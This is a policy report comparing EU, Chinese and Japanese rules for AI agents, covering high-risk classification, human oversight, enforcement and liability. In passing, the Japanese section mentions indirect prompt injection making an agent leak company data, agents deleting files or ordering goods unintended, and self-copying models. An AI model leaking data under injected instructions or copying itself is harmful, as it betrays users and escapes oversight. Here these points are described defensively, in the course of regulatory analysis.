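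The Act bans some practices for any AI system. The Commission considers the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities particularly relevant to agents, and notes that developers may have to build in safeguards to comply. A shopping assistant that exploited an elderly person's confusion to sell them unnecessary insurance could break these bans if it caused significant harm. Item 5 of the Chinese guidelines has a similar aim but carries no penalty.

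Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers tools made for that purpose, and it can also apply to a general agent if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the developer has not taken reasonable precautions.

Transparency duties began on 2 August 2026. Under Article 50, chatbots and other interactive systems must tell people they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* notes that the Commission's guidance on the article names agents as an example. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice on labeling AI content, which the European Commission (2026) and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, have accepted as adequate for this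 purpose.

China's labeling rules hardly cover the tenant's email to the landlord. Under the EU AI Act, if an agent negotiated with the landlord over several messages, its developer would probably have to make sure the landlord knew that it was an AI. A single email that the tenant dictated is less clearly an interaction with AI. The EU also requires machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, which China does not.

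A third set of duties applies to developers of general-purpose models, whatever products the models end up in. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones, whose failures could do large-scale damage. A model's autonomy and use of tools can decide whether the Commission puts it in this class, so a model can attract more duties because of what it can do, even if nobody has yet decided what it will be used for. Developers of these models must notify the Commission, then assess and reduce the risks. Most of the relevant companies have signed a code of practice for this, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, and parts of that code deal with autonomous capabilities and use in agents.

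### High-risk systems

The most detailed requirements apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is, or helps to keep safe, a product such as a medical device that already needs outside testing. It can also be high-risk because its developer intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The listed uses fall into eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
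- employment
- essential private and public services, such as credit and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The list is exhaustive, so a use not on it is not high-risk under Annex III, even if it belongs to one of these areas. Classification depends on the system's "intended purpose", which officials determine from the developer's instructions, advertising and technical documents.

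Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its data for bias, meet standards for accuracy and cybersecurity, keep technical documentation and monitor the system after sale. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it.

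Article 14 sets out what oversight means. In the official wording, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces, the people in charge of a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of the tendency to trust its output too readily
- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it has produced
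- stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The provider can build these measures into the software or specify them for the deployer to carry out. They must be proportionate to the risk, the setting and the system's autonomy, so an agent that works for hours without supervision needs stronger measures than a program that suggests one answer at a time.

Article 14 does not generally require anyone to approve an action in advance. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. For other systems, monitoring and a stop button might be enough. These safeguards work less well for an agent than for a program that only makes recommendations, because the agent may already have acted, for example by sending rejection letters, before anyone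 presses the button.

### An agent that screens applicants and books meetings

Suppose a software company in Lyon builds an agent on another firm's model and sells it to employers. A furniture maker in Ghent uses it to screen 400 applications for one job. The agent reads the CVs, compares them with the job description and gives the personnel manager a ranked list of five candidates.

This is a high-risk use. The European Commission's *Employment* contains an almost identical example, in which recruiters can overrule the ranking but the system is still high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the decision. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, apply the same reasoning to human involvement in general. A provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification by adding a person who signs off, since the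 Act already requires human oversight of every high-risk system.

Systems that fall within a listed use but pose little risk can be exempt. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) explains the four grounds for exemption. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past human decisions, or prepare material for an assessment without making the assessment itself. Ranking candidates fits none of these. A system that profiles people can never be exempt, and an agent that scores applicants on their personal data almost certainly profiles them.

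The duties then fall on three companies. The model's developer must meet the rules for general-purpose models. The Lyon company is the provider of a high-risk system, so it must do the risk management, prepare the documents and design the controls. The furniture maker is the deployer, so it must put suitable people in charge of the agent and carry out the oversight measures the provider specifies. Both the provider and the deployer must also help their staff learn about AI, though the Omnibus softened this duty, which no longer requires any particular level of knowledge.

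The Lyon company could try to avoid this by dividing the work among three agents, one to extract skills from the CVs, one to score them and one to draft the shortlist. The European Commission explicitly rejects this approach in its draft guidance. If linked agents together serve a high-risk purpose, officials should treat them as one system.

Next, the furniture maker uses the agent to arrange interviews. It checks calendars, proposes times, sends reminders and notes that one candidate needs a sign language interpreter. The Commission also includes this among its examples, and exempts it as a narrow procedural task. The tool's provider still has to document why the tool qualifies for the exemption before selling it, and register it in an EU database. Booking ordinary meetings with customers does not come under any listed use. The Commission likewise places tools for booking desks and planning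 business trips outside the employment category.

But the Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, not by the task it is doing at a given moment. If the Lyon company sells one agent for both jobs, the agent is high-risk. The scheduling part is exempt from that classification only if it is separable and does not influence the choice of candidates. That would be hard to argue if the agent gave the best interview times to the highest-ranked applicants.

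The outcome is less certain if the Lyon company sells the agent only for booking meetings and the furniture maker tells it to rank CVs anyway. Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose and so makes it high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. The furniture maker would then have to document and assess software it did not write. It is unclear whether typing one instruction changes the intended purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidance on Article 25, which may settle this.

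Many agents are sold for general office work. The European Commission proposes treating high-risk uses as part of such an agent's intended purpose unless the provider clearly and consistently excludes them, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. If a company's advertisements show its agent sorting CVs, excluding that use in the terms of service would not be enough.

This guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. The consultation ran until 23 July, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026).

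### Dates, enforcers and fines

The Omnibus moved the deadlines for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties for uses listed in Annex III had been due on 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. These are the dates now in force, from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*:

| Date | What applies |
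|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of all the rules then in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material; end of the transition period for marking AI content |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems listed in Annex III |
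| 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems in regulated products |

The agent in Ghent can therefore rank applicants for another year, and possibly longer, before Article 14 applies to it. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, or until August 2030 at the latest if it is meant for public authorities. Agents change often, and replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change, so the exemption probably won't last for most private providers.

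The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that the AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. Which of them supervises an agent depends largely on who made it. The AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models. It also supervises most systems that a company builds on its own model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities supervise the other systems. They also supervise systems in some sensitive fields, such as critical infrastructure and the courts, even if the same company made both the model and the system.

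A national authority would supervise the Lyon company because the company uses another firm's model. If the model's developer sold its own hiring agent, the AI Office would supervise that developer, while a national authority would still supervise the furniture maker. If a national authority suspects a breach by a company that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the office to look into it, and the office must answer within four months. The AI Office can inspect premises and order a company to give access to its system and keep data.

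Article 99 of the Act sets the fines for AI systems. The maximum is 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, according to Sage IT's *How does the EU AI Act apply to AI agents*, and 15 million euros or 3% for breaches of the high-risk duties, according to Glacis' *Is Employment AI High-Risk Under EU AI Act?*. The AI Office can also impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that refuses an inspection or ignores an order.

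### The dispute over intended purpose

Critics object that the Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, when many agents do whatever the user asks. The maker of a program that ranks CVs can easily state its purpose. But a general office agent might book a meeting and then rank job applicants, and its provider has to classify it before any customer has used it.

The Commission's proposal for broadly marketed systems deals with this, but read literally, it would make a general office agent high-risk because the agent can assess CVs. The provider could then either meet the full requirements, even for customers who only want their meetings booked, or stop the agent from ranking people, which is hard to do reliably when users can phrase the request in many ways.

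Defenders of the Act reply that it is deliberately technology-neutral. An applicant wrongly rejected by an agent is no better off than one wrongly rejected by an older scoring program, so the same duties should apply. Freshfields reads the draft guidance as a sign that providers can't avoid the high-risk category by using agentic or modular designs. The Commission also has to review the list of high-risk uses every year and can add to it without a new law. The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse includes interaction with other AI systems, so the provider of a high-risk agent has to consider what another company's agent might send it. The older Chinese rules mostly don't cover this danger.

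The defenders have the better case on hiring, because the rules clearly cover an agent that ranks applicants. The hard questions are about which company is responsible.

The critics have a stronger case on actions outside the eight areas. The agent that buys a non-refundable ticket to Tokyo is not on the list, so Article 14 does not require it to have a stop button or to ask before paying. Adding such purchases to the list would be awkward, because the high-risk category is meant for significant threats to health, safety or fundamental rights, and losing 4,900 yuan is not such a threat. This can produce odd results. An assistant that pays the wrong electrician is not high-risk, but the Commission's examples class a platform that ranks self-employed tradespeople for consumers as high-risk because the ranking affects their livelihoods.

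A defender of the Act could fairly answer that consumer law is meant to deal with wasted money, as it is in China, and that the Act leaves that law in place. The Commission has not ruled out going further. The AI Office is monitoring agents, may develop a strategy for their risks, and has included agent safety and security in a call for tenders for technical help.

### The EU and China on five points

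In June, Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026) listed the simplification of the AI Act alongside Chinese "rules for intelligent agents". The Chinese guidelines are not binding, so a fair comparison with the Act has to also include China's older AI rules and statutes.

| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | None for agents; they count as AI systems | Five capabilities, from perception to execution |
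| Trigger for duties | A listed use, contact with people, or a general-purpose model | Mainly services offered to the public; the guidelines add the field of use |
| Human control | Overseers can monitor, override and stop a high-risk system | The guidelines give users the final say over what an agent does by itself |
| Checks before launch | The provider's own assessment for most listed uses; outside testing for some systems | Filing or registration with the CAC, sometimes with a security assessment |
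| Penalties | Up to 35 million euros or 7% of turnover | None in the guidelines; usually up to 100,000 yuan under a departmental rule, and far more under statutes |

The Chinese definition is narrower, because it would exclude an agent without memory, which could still be an AI system in the EU. This has little effect for now, since no penalty in China depends on meeting the definition. In the EU, however, whether the Act applies to a company's software depends on whether that software is an AI system.

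China's Interim Measures don't cover the Suzhou factory's purchasing agent because only the factory's own staff use it. The EU AI Act has no such exclusion for internal tools. If the factory were in the EU and used the agent to rank applicants for a warehouse job, it would have duties from December 2027. Buying cardboard boxes is not a listed use, so if the agent did only that, the factory would have almost as few duties as it has in China.

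The guidelines' provisions on human control address the ticket buyer's problem more directly than the Act's do. Item 6, on decision authority, applies to any agent and favours the user. Article 14 of the Act applies only to high-risk systems and gives control to the deployer's staff, so in the hiring example the personnel manager can overrule the agent but the applicant cannot. Article 14's advantage is that officials will be able to enforce it.

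Chinese officials see more products before launch than European officials do. A company in Hangzhou normally registers a chatbot or shopping assistant before releasing it, whereas the Lyon company would assess its own hiring agent, because outside testing under Annex III currently applies only to biometric systems. But the European provider has to give more information about how its system behaves than a Chinese filing requires, though a national authority might not read it until something has gone wrong. The Act also defines a recall, which the guidelines only mention, as returning a system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling it.

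The maximum fines are higher in the EU than in China, but the gap is smaller than it looks from China's departmental rules, because the country's Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 5% of turnover. Timing narrows the gap further, since European authorities cannot fine anyone for poor oversight of a hiring agent until December 2027, the same month that drafting of China's mandatory standard for agents is due to finish. If that standard covers unwanted purchases, it will go further on them than the AI Act's high-risk rules.

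## How Japan's guidance treats agents

Japan's national AI law, the AI Promotion Act, contains no penalties. Japan's parliament passed it in May 2025, and it came fully into force that September. Most of the official advice on agents is in a separate document, the AI Guidelines for Business. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published the current version, 1.2, on 31 March 2026, more than five weeks before China's guidelines came out.

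### The AI Promotion Act

The Act's main aim is to promote research on AI and its use across the economy. It also directs the state to guard against misuse, such as crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. Under Article 7, businesses that develop, supply or use AI are to try to become more efficient and create new industries with it, and they must cooperate with government measures.

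That "must" is firmer than most of the wording in China's guidelines, but the Act sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. Under Article 16, the government studies cases in which improper use of AI has infringed people's rights, and gives businesses guidance and advice. If many travellers complained that an agent had bought them tickets they did not want, officials could look into the complaints and advise the developer to add a confirmation step, but they would need another law to fine the developer.

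According to the compliance website Tech Jacks Solutions, the International Bar Association describes Japan's system as based on the Act, the guidelines and existing law. It mentions copyright and personal information laws in particular. The ministries also warn businesses that an AI system giving legal or medical advice may break the laws that reserve such work for qualified people. Those laws apply to both chatbots and agents.

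### The AI Basic Plan

The Act requires the government to draw up an AI Basic Plan, and the Cabinet adopted the first one on 23 December 2025. Hamamoto, a columnist at the Japanese company TIMEWELL, lists its main commitments as investing over 1 trillion yen (roughly 6.5 billion US dollars) in AI, providing generative AI tools to 100,000 public servants, and expanding the country's AI Safety Institute towards 200 staff. None of these commitments is specific to agents.

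The second commitment makes the government a large customer, which gives it some influence over suppliers without new penalties. In June 2026 officials updated the rules for ministries' purchases of generative AI. The update covers high-risk uses and the role of Chief AI Officers (Digital Watch, *Japan strengthens generative AI procurement guidelines*, 2026).

### When agents entered the guidelines

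The AI Guidelines for Business date from April 2024. Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025), a law firm, lists a minor revision that November and version 1.1 in March 2025. Version 1.2 is the first to define agents and give detailed precautions for them, but version 1.1 apparently mentioned them. The ministries' marked-up appendix, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）別添（付属資料）* (2026), contains what looks like deleted text from version 1.1, which introduces agents in a few lines as autonomous systems that might raise productivity.

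The ministries set out the new definition on 12 March in *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), a summary of the planned changes. It defines an agent as an AI system that senses its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal. Unlike the Chinese definition, it does not require memory. Robots and self-driving cars come under a separate new term, "physical AI", whereas the Chinese agencies count some robots as agents.

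The ministries discussed "agentic AI", their term for arrangements in which several agents work together, only in footnotes, and planned to add a definition and a list of risks in a later year. In one footnote in the appendix, they warned that systems which connect to one another over the internet could become uncontrollable.

The ministries' *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026) describes the guidelines as support for voluntary efforts, and according to the appendix, nobody has to carry out everything in them. Hamamoto writes that version 1.2 makes agents "explicit regulatory targets" for the first time, but "regulatory" is too strong a word for voluntary guidance.

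### The risks the ministries name

In the appendix, the ministries warn that an agent acting autonomously may order goods or delete files in ways that no human intended, which almost exactly describes the case of the unwanted rice cooker. They list this under "hallucination", the tendency of generative AI to produce plausible falsehoods, so they treat the mistaken order as a kind of wrong output. This is a reasonable description of an agent that misreads a request, but it fits less well when the agent understands the request and still picks a ticket with two changes of plane.

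The ministries also describe several security risks. Agents take in information through many channels and connect to many outside systems, which gives attackers more ways in. An attacker who exploits a weakness could make an agent leak a company's internal data. The ministries list indirect prompt injection, the hidden-instruction attack that the Chinese guidelines omit, as a danger to AI systems in general. They add that agents' complex structure can make faults harder to find and fix.

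In another footnote, the guidance acknowledges that as agents become more autonomous, people may be unable to keep up with fast exchanges between AI systems. It suggests studying ways for these systems to monitor one another. For example, if a shopping assistant and a shop's agent exchange hundreds of offers in a minute, a person watching the screen will not stop a bad one in time, so a spending limit set beforehand would work better.

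### What each business should do

The guidelines divide businesses into developers, providers (who build AI into a product or service) and business users. One company can have more than one role. In one appendix example, an airline offers an agent that suggests destinations, checks for free seats, chooses a flight and confirms the booking. The airline built the system and runs the service, so it is both a developer and a provider. In another, a software company uses an outside service to build an agent and then sells it to others, so it is both a business user and a provider.

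The March summary lists these precautions for agents:

| Role | Suggested precautions |
|---|---|
| Developer | Keep the data an agent handles to a minimum; check that the model is genuine; do not mistake a model's stated reasons for an explanation of how it decided |
| Provider | Keep data to a minimum; restrict the tools and systems the agent can reach; set suitable permissions; build in a way for people to make decisions |
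| Business user | Check and report on the agent's operations regularly; have a person decide where the output could do serious harm; keep enough knowledge in-house to maintain code that agents write |

The ministries warn that a language model's stated reasons do not describe its internal logic. If an assistant pays the wrong electrician, its developer can ask the model why and will get a plausible answer, but an investigator would learn more from a log of the files the assistant opened and the payee it selected.

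The appendix suggests that developers of any AI system run experiments in a laboratory or another closed environment before release. It also lists what to do after an accident, such as returning to an earlier version, disconnecting the system from the network, or stopping it with a "kill switch".

The advice on human involvement is less precise. A provider should make it possible for a person to step in, and a business user should have a person decide when serious harm is possible. The summary does not give a sum of money or a list of actions that would require a human decision. The ministries are a little more specific about decisions that affect people. A company that uses AI output to help evaluate an individual should have a human make a reasonable judgment, so if the furniture maker in Ghent were in Japan, it should not leave its shortlist to the agent. The developers' chapter also recommends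 human judgment where a prediction is very uncertain or where the person affected needs a convincing reason.

The traveller who uses the airline's agent is a "non-business user", a group the guidelines do not address, so the traveller is protected only if the airline follows their advice.

### Liability and security

MIC and METI deal with responsibility for accidents largely through contracts. Their *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）別添（付属資料）概要* (2026) distinguishes contracts for general-purpose, customised and newly developed AI services, because the points to negotiate differ. It advises the parties to identify new kinds of risk, explain them reasonably and provide objective evidence. METI also has a checklist for AI contracts, which its official Nagano presented in July 2025 in *AIガバナンス関連施策の最新動向*.

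This helps a factory buying a purchasing agent, since the factory can negotiate who pays for a wrongly deleted record. It does little for the traveller, who can only accept the airline's terms, or for a supplier that has no contract with the agent's maker. The appendix notes that, under other laws, companies may owe damages if their AI system's output seriously infringes someone's rights, and senior managers may be liable for poor supervision.

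Outside government, JIPDEC, a Japanese foundation concerned with the use of information, published a report on agents by Matsushita in April 2026. *AIエージェントの実用化に向けた論点の整理* describes a shift from AI that people "use" to AI that they "entrust" with a task, and treats responsibility, safety and privacy as the three issues to settle. Because the person who entrusts a task sees only the result, the division of responsibility matters more than it did for chatbots.

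In March 2026, MIC issued technical guidelines for protecting AI systems, and version 1.2 refers developers and providers to them. The appendix advises developers to give each person or program only the access it needs, check where open-source components come from, and keep a list of the parts that make up an AI system. Item 9 of the Chinese guidelines has similar aims for the supply chain. Japan's AI Safety Institute updated its general guide to safety evaluation, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026), in July.

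### The case for voluntary guidance

Supporters of this approach can point to its speed. The ministries collected opinions on the latest revision in the second half of October 2025, met on 2 December to discuss an agenda that put agents first, and published the result at the end of March. The process took less than six months. The ministries plan to repeat it regularly, and Kitahama Partners' *The "AI Guidelines for Business (Ver1.2)" for fiscal year 2025 were published* (2026) describes the review as annual. By comparison, China's mandatory standard for agents is due to take 18 months just to draft.

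Japan's progress looks slower when compared with product releases. Matsushita notes that OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January 2025. Japan defined an agent 14 months later, and its fuller guidance on groups of agents is still to come.

A second argument is that heavy rules would discourage companies from using AI at all. The ministries want precautions to match the size and likelihood of a risk, and made the same case in *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.1版）* (2025). In the new appendix, they say that waiting until AI is perfectly safe is itself a risk. A shop that uses an agent to sort its stock list can follow a short checklist. A hospital can do much more, but it also decides how much is enough because the system is voluntary.

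There is some evidence that organisations act on the guidelines. The appendix describes how ten companies, including NEC, Fujitsu, SoftBank and IBM, and one city, Kobe, manage AI. Kobe drew on the guidelines and the EU AI Act to pass an ordinance that requires a risk assessment before officials use AI in administrative decisions. For uses that could seriously affect residents' rights, a central department reviews a worksheet of 48 items. For other uses, the head of the section goes through a simpler checklist. Kobe's officials would therefore have to do an assessment before using an agent to decide applications for benefits, while a private company could skip it.

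### The case against it

A company loses nothing directly by ignoring the guidelines. The firms with the most reason to ignore them, such as a small developer rushing to release a shopping assistant, may also be the ones whose agents need the most attention. Large companies have reputations to protect and staff to read the guidelines, which in version 1.2 have 42 pages of main text and 185 pages of annexes, according to Hamamoto.

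The ministries seem to share the concern about uptake. Their December agenda included the obstacles businesses face in using the guidelines, and the March summary acknowledges that the guidelines' growing length is a problem for local governments and small firms. METI responded with an introductory handbook, and MIC with a chatbot for finding relevant passages. These are signs that uptake is uneven. The ministries also surveyed businesses before the revision on how far they use the guidelines. The eleven organisations in the appendix are weak evidence of wide uptake, since the ministries were unlikely to choose organisations that had done nothing.

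Voluntary wording can also become weaker without much notice. In version 1.1, the ministries wrote that developers of the most advanced AI systems "should comply" with an international code of conduct agreed by the G7 countries. The marked-up appendix appears to change this to say that it is "desirable" to refer to the code. The dangers listed in the code include models that copy themselves and harm caused by a system's use of tools, both of which matter for agents.

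### Japan and China on five points

| | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A system that senses its environment and acts autonomously towards a goal | Five capabilities, from perception to execution |
| Trigger for duties | None in law for agents as such; the guidelines address every business according to its role and the risk | Mainly services offered to the public; the guidelines add the field of use |
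| Human control | Providers make human decisions possible; business users rely on them where serious harm could follow | The guidelines give users the final say over what an agent does by itself |
| Checks before launch | Voluntary testing | Filing or registration with the CAC, sometimes with a security assessment |
| Penalties | None in the Act or the guidelines; other laws have their own | None in the guidelines; usually up to 100,000 yuan under a departmental rule, and far more under statutes |

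If the Suzhou factory were in Japan, the guidance would class it as a business user, even though only its own staff use the purchasing agent. The ministries would advise it to check the agent's operations regularly and to have a person decide on actions that could do serious harm, which might include deleting a supplier's record. China's Interim Measures do not cover the factory, although TC260's July guide gives it similar advice. The factory could ignore the advice in either country without breaking an AI rule.

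The Chinese agencies approach human control by starting with the person who gives the agent a task, while the Japanese ministries start with the companies that make and use the agent. As written, Item 6 of the Chinese guidelines is better for the ticket buyer because it covers both the limits of the user's authorization and who has the final say. The Japanese advice is easier for an engineer to apply, since restricting an agent's tools and permissions is a familiar task. Neither text makes clear whether the ticket buyer's agent has to ask again before it pays.

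The two countries differ most in the binding rules behind the advice. The Hangzhou company has to consider registration, content controls and labels before releasing its shopping assistant, and officials can suspend the service if it breaks the Interim Measures. Japan's Promotion Act would not require an Osaka company with the same assistant to make an AI filing, nor would it let officials take the assistant offline. The company would still have to obey the laws on personal information, consumer protection and contracts. If the assistant bought an unwanted rice cooker, customers in both cities would rely on much the same kind of general law to get their money back.
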